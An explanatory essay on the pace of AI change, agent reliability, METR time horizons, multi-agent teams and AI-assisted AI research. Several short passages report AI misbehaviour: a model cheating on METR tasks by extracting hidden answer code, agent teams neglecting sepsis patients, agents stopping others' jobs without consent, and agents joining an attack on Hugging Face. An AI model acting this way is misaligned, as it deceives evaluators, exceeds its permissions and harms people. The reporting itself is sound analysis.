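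Evans and colleagues instead explain the same episode by language and accumulated culture. If they are right, comparing single brains is misleading, since a person who grew up alone in a forest wouldn't reach the Moon either. Genewein and colleagues similarly credit culture and the division of labour with most of the recent growth in human ability. They argue that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity while farming or hunting for his food, even with every relevant book to hand.

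But a social explanation still allows for a threshold. Suppose a group invents five new techniques per generation for every hundred it knows. If it also forgets six, its knowledge slowly shrinks, but if better teaching reduces the loss to four, it grows without limit. A slight improvement in memory or speech could have made that difference. AI also doesn't have to follow the human pattern. Genewein and colleagues note that AI developers can change a system's basic design quickly, while human genes change very slowly, so improvements to individual systems may matter more for AI than they have for people since our species appeared.

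### How much comes from combination

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed that programmers use language models through coding agents rather than directly. These products turn a model's latent abilities into something useful at work.

It is harder to tell whether combining agents creates new abilities or mostly multiplies those of one good model. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial, because the "specialists" are frequently copies of one general model with different instructions. The groups gain mainly by working in parallel. This may not matter much for the incremental argument, since a general model that improves in small steps would also fit it. It matters more for the claim that the change will be distributed,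 because whoever owns the general model owns the source of most of the group's abilities.

### When adoption pays, and for whom

The premise about adoption is ordinary economics, but a system may burden people other than those who decide to adopt it. *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how software for routine processes such as hiring, travel and purchasing often makes the office that runs the process more productive by passing work on to everyone who fills in the forms. The organisation as a whole then gains less than it appears to. A company may also profit from an automated help line that its customers detest. A long series of such adoptions can leave people worse off even if each one benefits the organisation that makes it.

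Many people also don't use improvements that are already available to them. In 2025, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used its reasoning models on a given day. These figures come from Altman and are cited in an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly that draws on an interview with Narayanan.

Developers may also deliberately delay a model's general release. A company might, for example, wait until its filters against misuse improve, even if many customers would pay for the model sooner. Genewein and colleagues expect that accidents, public hostility or regulation could cause other deliberate delays. A delay spreads change over a longer time only if development slows too, because otherwise the improvements arrive in a batch.

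Competition works against such restraint. Genewein and colleagues describe how companies and states that adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse tend to lose influence. So the premise is roughly right over a decade but unreliable over a year or two, when a few developers and regulators can decide whether adoption is smooth or comes in bursts.

### AI as a normal technology

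Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor accept much of the incremental argument, but they expect slower and more familiar change than the singularity writers did. The title of their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, misleads people. Narayanan says that "normal" does not mean mundane, and that AI is transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is the scale used to define transformative AI. He and Kapoor disagree with Vinge about how long the change will take and whether the old ways of predicting the future will fail.

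They divide the path from a new capability to its effects into four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, illustrates them with software:

| Stage | Example from software |
| --- | --- |
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Individuals create simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation |

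In the last stage, organisations reorganise around the technology. Software might become so cheap to write that each team has its own, and software companies might no longer be needed. Narayanan stresses that this is speculation. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun, even among programmers.

Narayanan's main precedent is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they realised that electricity could carry power wherever they needed it, and could then arrange the whole building around an assembly line. This also required new ways of hiring and training workers and new labour laws. By his account, the whole process took forty years. The electricity companies could not have made these changes for the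 factories, and he doubts that AI companies can reorganise everyone else's work.

Narayanan adds a reason specific to AI, which is that agents are unreliable. A score of 70% on a test can mean that an agent always succeeds on seven tasks in ten, or that it fails unpredictably three times in ten on any task. A company can safely hand over the seven tasks in the first case but very little in the second. His team tested models released by three leading developers over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability, which covers consistency and several related qualities, rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties at once, which are being general-purpose, being automated and being trusted with high stakes.

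He also gives examples of jobs that survived technology expected to eliminate them. AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. The number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that they would be almost extinct within five years. When work becomes cheaper, demand for it often grows. In medicine, the slowest step may be a clinical trial that needs thousands of people and takes ten to fifteen years, and better AI cannot speed up the course of a patient's illness.

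The thesis concerns the later stages, so evidence about it has to come from what people do with the models. The quality of the newest model is weak evidence for or against it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gently criticizes people who adopted the view because GPT-5 disappointed them. By the same reasoning, a spectacular new model wouldn't refute it.

The thesis now has an important exception. O'Reilly quotes the earlier position, that the arrival of recursive self-improvement would not break the usual patterns. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and he names self-improvement, the case that worried Good, as a possible cause. He still argues that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, because intelligence, economic usefulness and self-improvement are different things and none guarantees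 the others.

### What programmers produce

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan treats programmers' work as a leading indicator because they adopted AI agents early. He reports that the data contradict the idea that if agents made programmers ten times as productive, employers would need only a tenth as many. In every case of layoffs blamed on AI that he and his collaborators examined, the company was under financial pressure and found AI a more convenient explanation. Layoffs are an incomplete measure, though, because a firm that needs fewer programmers can also stop hiring.

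Narayanan's explanation is that writing code was never the bottleneck in most projects. He puts writing and debugging code at perhaps a third of software work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and taking responsibility for the result. He thinks these parts are arguably growing as AI shortens the coding.

If he is right, the amount of code programmers write is a poor guide to what they produce. If managers ordered every developer to propose twice as many code changes, they might well get them within months. But a proposed change is only a step towards a product, and developers can meet a quota by splitting the same work into smaller changes.

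The other two-thirds of the work limits how much faster coding can speed up releases. Suppose a new release of a program takes 100 hours of work, 33 of them spent on coding. If AI makes coding three times as fast, those 33 hours shrink to 11 and the release takes 78 hours. The same team can then produce about 28% more releases. Even instant coding would raise the number of releases by only about half.

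By the same arithmetic, the effects may not stay slow. If AI removes the first 5 of the 100 hours, output rises by about 5%. If 10 hours of human work remain and AI removes 5 of those, output doubles. Equal steps in automation have small effects at the beginning and very large ones near the end, provided that there is demand for the extra output. Modest effects so far are therefore what one would expect whether AI's effects will stay modest or accelerate sharply once AI can do the deciding and the testing.

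### What earlier transitions can prove

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, interprets them as arguing that because AI's effects are arriving gradually, AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. It argues that even if the effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that they will continue to do so.

The objection is logically correct, and the precedents are too few to settle the question statistically. Historians can study only a handful of technologies as important as electricity. Apes evolved into people only once, and Yudkowsky interprets that as a sudden leap, while Evans and colleagues interpret it as the growth of societies. An analogy with either technology or evolution is useful only if the cause that set the pace then is also present now.

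It is fairly clear that the pace of electrification depended on how quickly people could work out what the new factory should look like, persuade each other, retrain and rebuild. Electric motors could not help them with any of this. AI agents might, since designing a workflow, writing a training manual and planning a new building are all cognitive tasks. If people continue to do most of that work, forty years is a reasonable guide to how long adaptation could take. If agents take it over, that figure is of little use for estimating how long the planning will take, although construction and legislation will still take time.

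## Agents that use tools and divide work

To take over the planning and retraining that made electrification slow, agents will have to finish long jobs without an early mistake ruining the rest. They may also have to work in groups, since no agent yet does everything well. Companies already sell agents that do both, and researchers have begun to measure the limits of each ability.

### A chain of tool calls

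Suppose an official asks an agent which of a city's bridges are overdue for inspection. The model first writes a plan to find the list of bridges and the date of each one's last inspection, compare the dates with the legal limit, and report the result. It then calls a tool to open the inspection records and finds that some dates have the day first and others the month first. It adds a step to the plan to convert them to one format, runs a few lines of code to do this, checks that no date is in the future, and continues with the comparison.

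Each step depends on the results of earlier ones. If the model overlooks the two date formats, it will read 4 March as 3 April. The later steps will then run without errors on the wrong dates, and the official will get a list that looks fine but includes the wrong bridges.

### Why small gains in reliability matter

Suppose a job takes *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure spoils the job. The chance of finishing is then *p*ⁿ. This equals one half when *n* = ln 2 / (−ln *p*), which is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate.

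| Success per step | Steps with an even chance of finishing | Steps with an 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

An increase in an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% is hard to see when testing single steps, because a tester would expect one failure in 200 trials instead of two. But it lets the agent handle jobs about twice as long with the same overall chance of success.

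People who need one particular job done will see a more abrupt change. An agent's chance of finishing a 500-step job is under 1% if it gets each step right 99% of the time, about 8% at 99.5%, and about 61% at 99.9%. Steady improvement in per-step reliability can therefore look like a sudden new ability, which will appear at a different time for each job.

An agent that corrects its errors can fail at a step and still finish the job. Suppose the agent that succeeds at 99% of steps also checks its work, catches half of its failures and redoes those steps. Only about 0.5% of steps then leave an error behind, so it gets as far as an agent that is 99.5% reliable and never checks its work. If it catches nine failures in ten, only about 0.1% of steps leave an error, and it has an even chance of finishing about 690 steps without one. Failures are easy to catch when a program crashes or a test fails,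 but much harder to catch with the bridges, because a wrong date looks just like a right one.

This matches findings from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. Its original paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growing length of the tasks AI can complete mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

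Redoing a step helps only if the second attempt can turn out differently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help with the mixed third. The agent presumably lacked some skill needed for the tasks it always failed, and the simple formula does not describe such failures.

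### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR estimates it as follows:

1. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times gives the length of a task. For some tasks METR has to rely on expert estimates instead.
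2. An agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, *P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ), where *t* is the human time, *P* is the agent's chance of success and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% horizon is *h*, where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

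A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people ten hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than that. A thousand separate one-hour problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. METR wants tasks that are harder to split, such as debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes another fault.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and GPT-5 reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. Gary Marcus puts its 50% horizon at about 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at about 4 hours. These figures fit the logistic curve with β equal to 1. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because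 measuring one would require many more very short tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main weakness of these systems.

The original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's later plot shows it doubling about every four months.

### Where the measurements become unreliable

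Models are now almost too capable for METR's test to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the test's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR calls figures above 16 hours unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

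In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and some that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models still improve exponentially on some tasks, but they are weaker where judgement matters. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

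A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for them than tasks that take 2. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain, which makes individual horizons less reliable than METR's trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons in several ways that allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

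Ordinary work is also messier than METR's test tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring. METR's two-hour tasks are comparable to what a new hire, not someone who knows the project, could do in two hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded at 46% of the company's real research tasks that needed two to four hours of human work, and at 35% of those that needed four to eight. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on such work is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

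These results don't fit the simple formula either. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and 46% would fall to 21%. It fell only to 35%, so agents must be failing at many of these tasks for reasons other than length. That would also explain why they succeed at a third of the long tasks but reach 80% only on the shortest.

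### The patchwork hypothesis

Agents have different weaknesses, partly because developers build each scaffold for one kind of work, which can make the agent worse at other kinds. Giving each part of a job to an agent that is good at it is one way around this. Tomašev and colleagues build on this idea when they hypothesize that the first AGI may be a patchwork of agents.

For example, four agents could work together on a financial report. Agent A, the coordinator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses trends using those figures and the market news. Agent A then summarises the results in a report that none of the four could have written alone.

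The example shows how routing works, but it is weak support for the idea that several agents are needed. B, C and D differ mainly in their tools, and a developer could give all three tools to one model. The hypothesis is more convincing where skills are hard to combine. For instance, training an agent for one skill may have made it worse at others, or the job may involve more text than one model can process at once.

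Cost is another reason to divide work among models. A top model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Suppose the best model costs 20 cents a task, a small specialist costs 1 cent, and the specialist can handle 90 of every 100 tasks. Sending all 100 to the best model costs $20. A program that sends it only the 10 hard tasks, and the rest to the specialist, cuts the bill to $2.90. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect progress to depend less on one model that can do everything and more on programs that direct work to many different agents.

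Shared protocols make a network of agents and tools practical. Two of them, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, give agents common formats for using tools and communicating with one another. If 50 agents need to use 200 tools and every agent-tool pair needs its own connection, developers have to write 10,000 connections. With a common format, each agent and each tool needs only one, or 250 in all.

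The patchwork could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues say that a network would still count, in a weaker sense, if it hired people for narrow or physical jobs, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinated the work. Such a network could have general ability before robots could do the physical jobs.

The reliability calculation helps explain why Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could form either slowly or suddenly. When one specialist improves, only the jobs that use it benefit, so the network's ability grows a little at a time. A better coordinating program improves every kind of job at once, so ability could jump. If the program picks the right agent 80% of the time, it gets all ten hand-offs in a job right only about 11% of the time. If a new program picks correctly 98% of the time, that figure rises to about 82%. The jump would be large only if routing had been the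 main obstacle, because even a perfect coordinator won't help much if the specialists are unreliable.

### Do groups do more than their members?

Some of the most impressive results of 2026 came from groups of agents working together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that OpenAI used a large number of agents for its Navier–Stokes result. It also cites Shen and colleagues (2026), who found that simulated consulting and software firms staffed by agents were more effective than single agents, but less aligned with what people wanted.

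But other studies found no advantage to using several agents. Xu and colleagues (2026) found that one agent often matches a team whose members all run on the same model. Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations and found that coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks, in which each step depends on the last.

A group of agents can finish a job faster when it can split the job into independent parts. When the steps depend on one another, adding agents mostly adds hand-offs, and each one is another chance for an error. For the same reason, a thousand agents with two-hour horizons are not equivalent to one agent with a two-thousand-hour horizon.

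A single model can also provide some of the benefits of discussion, so a developer who wants a second opinion may not need a second agent. Evans and colleagues describe debate-like reasoning inside single models, which Kim and colleagues (2026) studied.

Searching a database is much easier to divide. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. The same search would have taken one agent more than two years of continuous work. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

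Anthropic's claim to the discovery soon led to a dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) adds that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. The size of the search is not in dispute, so the case is good evidence that agents can divide up an enormous amount of reading. It is weaker evidence that the agents came up with the scientific idea, since people may have guided them more than Anthropic's account implies.

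Groups made of copies can also have trouble dividing work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which nine agents with identical instructions each chose between two services without seeing one another's choices. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two, though the agents did not know this. An old report listed A as having no capacity, but a newer record, which the agents shared, showed that A had just completed a job, so choosing A was sensible. But when all nine agents chose A, only six jobs finished and B went unused, although the two services could have completed eight. The agents could not tell which of them should act differently. If each had instead chosen A with a probability of 81%, the group would have finished 7.29 jobs on average.

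### Groups that behave worse

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents makes the same choices about safety as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, agents wrote software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions called for catching at least 95% of cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14. Even perfect software could catch at most half of the cases without overspending, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

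Software written by a single agent running on Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points more cases than software written by a team of agents made up of one manager and eight programmers. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent Anthropic models and 5 points or less for two less capable ones. The gap did not grow with capability in another task, which required recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, so tests of single agents can't predict how a team will behave.

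Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists know from studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. The manager gave each programmer one part of the software. The teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, so they discovered fewer of the missed patients. When they did discover harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours shrinks the gap by 84%. This explanation fits the news task less well.

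Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Putting one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, worked better, as did having the manager write a safety document that everyone received. The document seems to work by making the programmers more cautious, since it did not lead to more testing. The study tested only Anthropic models and treats the single agent's choice as the right one. Still, it is worrying that dividing the work made the teams care less about patients when nobody had instructed them to.

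Paliskara and colleagues studied a different arrangement, in which each agent works for a different person. They compared such teams with a single coordinator that acted for everyone. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could communicate:

| Task | Measure | One coordinator | One agent per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
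| Merging code before a deadline | Value of merged changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Booking urgent clinic patients | Patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Part of the problem was that many agents did nothing. When the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent. Among the personal assistants, the agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the user's request, but in a third to a half of cases it committed to the order before the request arrived.

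These failures have fairly simple remedies, though each setting needs a different one. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking and using information from other callers raised the team's success from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Blocking an assistant from placing an order until it had read its messages fixed 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, compared with 46% for simply trying again. So the coordinator's advantage isn't permanent. But these remedies need someone who can write rules for all the agents, as a lab can, and there may be nobody to do that when strangers' agents meet on a public website.

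Agents can also coordinate effectively for purposes that nobody approved. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

### One general model or many specialists

The main objection to the patchwork hypothesis is that a stronger general model will be able to do what the scaffold and the specialists now do. Developers write software that gets a model to plan, or train a specialist to read company accounts, and the next general model plans without the software and reads accounts as well as the specialist. Drexler's expectation of separate services ran into this problem when large language models arrived. Tomašev and colleagues listed long tasks among the things agents could not yet do, because most models then had time horizons below three hours.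 Mythos Preview has since reached about 16 hours without a network of specialists. A patchwork AGI might therefore exist only briefly, until one model could do everything the network does.

Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress came from code interpreters, verification and other software around the models. If so, that software is not disappearing as models improve. Time horizons cannot separate the software's contribution from the model's, because METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model and measures the two together. Running each new model in last year's scaffold, and last year's model in the new one, would help.

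Cost is a better reason to expect specialists to last. Even if the best model can do everything, firms won't want to pay its price for simple work such as sorting invoices. Tomašev and colleagues think that specialists might remain slightly cheaper even if top models became much cheaper, but the saving would then be small. If the price of the best model in the earlier example fell from 20 cents to 2, using specialists would save 90 cents per hundred tasks instead of $17.10, and many firms would not run a router to save that little. Coordination also costs money. When Paliskara and colleagues ran three of their settings once with every arrangement of agents, the teams that could communicate accounted for well over half of the text processed.

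Dividing work among agents still has advantages as models get stronger. For example, a thousand copies of a model can read a thousand databases at once. This is a reason to expect a future with many agents, though they could all be copies of one company's model.

Specialist agents are most likely to remain in use if they have access that others lack. A general model can learn to read medical records, but that doesn't give it permission to open a particular hospital's files. A hospital's agent and an insurer's agent would still have to deal with each other even if both ran on the same model, because they would work for different owners and have access to different information. Getting a treatment approved and paid for would therefore depend on the network of agents, even if a single model had general intelligence.

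## Models that help build models

AI companies give agents access to the code, computing clusters and training data behind their next models. Few outsiders have this access. Models now do some AI research jobs almost entirely and others hardly at all, so their effect on the research depends on which jobs they do and how much people still decide.

### Supplying the lessons

A language model learns from text, and another model can write some of that text. Suppose a developer wants its next model to be better at mathematics. The current model attempts each of several thousand problems 20 times, a program compares its answers with the known answers, and the developer trains the next model only on solutions that reached the right answer. If the current model solves a hard problem one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The next model can therefore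 learn from correct solutions to problems that its predecessor usually got wrong. The gain comes from checking the answers, so the method works best where a computer can do this.

Models also filter text that people wrote. A strong model rates a sample of web pages by how much a student would learn from them. A small, fast program learns to imitate those ratings and then scores billions of pages. People choose the standard and the cut-off, but they read only a tiny sample of the result.

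In *distillation*, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". People choose both models and the tasks. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might assign a probability of 90% to "Canberra", 7% to "Sydney" and 1% to "Melbourne". The student learns from all of these probabilities, rather than from the single continuation in an ordinary training text. If the developer can't see the probabilities, it can train the student on the teacher's written answers instead. Distillation mostly makes existing ability cheaper to run, since a student that imitated its teacher perfectly would be no better than the teacher. But a model that is cheap to run can filter pages or attempt problems millions of times, which helps with the other jobs.

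Grading gives one model more influence over another. People cannot read millions of answers to decide which ones to reward in training, so a second model compares each answer with a written standard and scores it. The grader's errors then affect what the new model learns. If the grader scores long answers slightly higher, the new model will write long answers, whether or not they are better. People write the standard and check some of the scores.

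*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concludes from public evidence that the leading companies are close to handing all work of this sort over to AI. This includes generating and filtering data, supplying rewards and writing research code.

### Code, chips and algorithms

Training a large model requires software that feeds data to thousands of chips, restarts failed machines and records the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how an agent helped when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer set the goal but left the method to Claude, which had access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes,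 then reproduced the fault and confirmed a repair. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two or three days.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better algorithms. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any version of the first. Google's Gemini models propose changes, and the system runs and scores each new version. The best versions go into a database, which supplies examples for the next round of proposals.

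According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve found a program for scheduling work in Google's data centres that recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. Another program it found made one calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by 1%. That calculation must have taken about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for Google's AI chips, and the chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly.

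Gemini models have made it cheaper to train Gemini models, which is Good's loop on a very small scale. People chose each problem and wrote the program that scored the answers. AlphaEvolve needs such a program, and nobody knows how to write one that quickly scores a research agenda.

### Running experiments

A machine learning experiment often consists of changing training code, running it, measuring the result and deciding what to change next. Anthropic tests every model it releases on this kind of work. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

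These figures don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The possible gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and the code for a frontier model has already had a lot of attention. Anthropic makes this point itself and says the informative part is how the models compare with each other or with the human researcher. In less than a year, Claude went from somewhat below a skilled person's result to far above it. But as in AlphaEvolve's work, people set the goal and a computer can measure success.

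Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a project it published in April 2026. The project studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The scale for measuring this runs from 0%, the weak model's performance alone, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the two models scored 60 and 80 points on a test, a method that recovered 23% of the gap would score 64.6 points, and one that recovered 97% would score 79.4.

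Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, shared their findings with one another and designed every experiment. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, or a little over $22 an hour. If the two people worked ordinary weeks, they put in about a tenth as many hours, so the result doesn't compare skill per hour. It is still impressive, because a company can buy another 800 agent-hours far more easily than it can hire ten more researchers.

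People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This could be because the agents partly fitted their methods to the test, which is easy to do over hundreds of hours with a fixed score to improve. But small-scale findings by human researchers often fail to transfer too, so the imperfect transfer doesn't show that the agents did this.

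### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic compared Claude's choices about what to do next in an investigation with researchers' choices. It reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude had worked together on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It then gave various Claude models the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better.

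Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, the sampling error on each figure is about four percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so the test doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. Anthropic also tried 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Assuming Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when the researchers had gone wrong and 20% when their next step was strong, it would beat them overall only if more than about two-thirds of their decisions were mistakes like the ones chosen. The judge was also a Claude model, which may share the other models' preferences.

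These are decisions about the next hour or two of work. Deciding which problems a company should study is much harder to test, since the results may take years and nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have produced. Anthropic says large gaps remain between Claude and people in choosing goals, and it considers this the main difference between current AI and a system that could design its own successor. It also argues that most progress in AI comes from enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so models could do most of the work without having a great idea. Both claims seem right, but even this kind of progress requires someone to decide what to enlarge.

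### What the companies report

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude's share had passed 90% by November.

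The first figure may be too low, because it counts only the lines that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude, and those records have gaps. With eight times as much code per engineer as in 2024, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times an engineer's entire output that year. Engineers who spend their days directing and reviewing Claude are unlikely to type more than before, so much of that 20% is probably code that other software generated or that Claude wrote without being credited.

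By Anthropic's own account, the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 repairs that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The repairs are useful, but Anthropic did not save four years, because it would never have assigned anyone to the job.

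Staff surveys have different problems. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI, and the median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR concluded that an earlier survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also doubts the March figure and says better measurements would be hard but possible to get.

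OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median agent use in the company's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' total working time. In August, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, and Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of 5.7 for November.

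An agent-day is not worth the same as a researcher's day, and these figures would rise even if half of the agents' work were useless. OpenAI's data on types of work are more informative. Its researchers sorted agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, design, building, running, analysis, and communicating the findings. Output in all six grew between January and August. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and agents have since done much more troubleshooting of technical problems and monitoring of training runs. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments after attendance declined. High-level planning is still a minimal part of agents' output.

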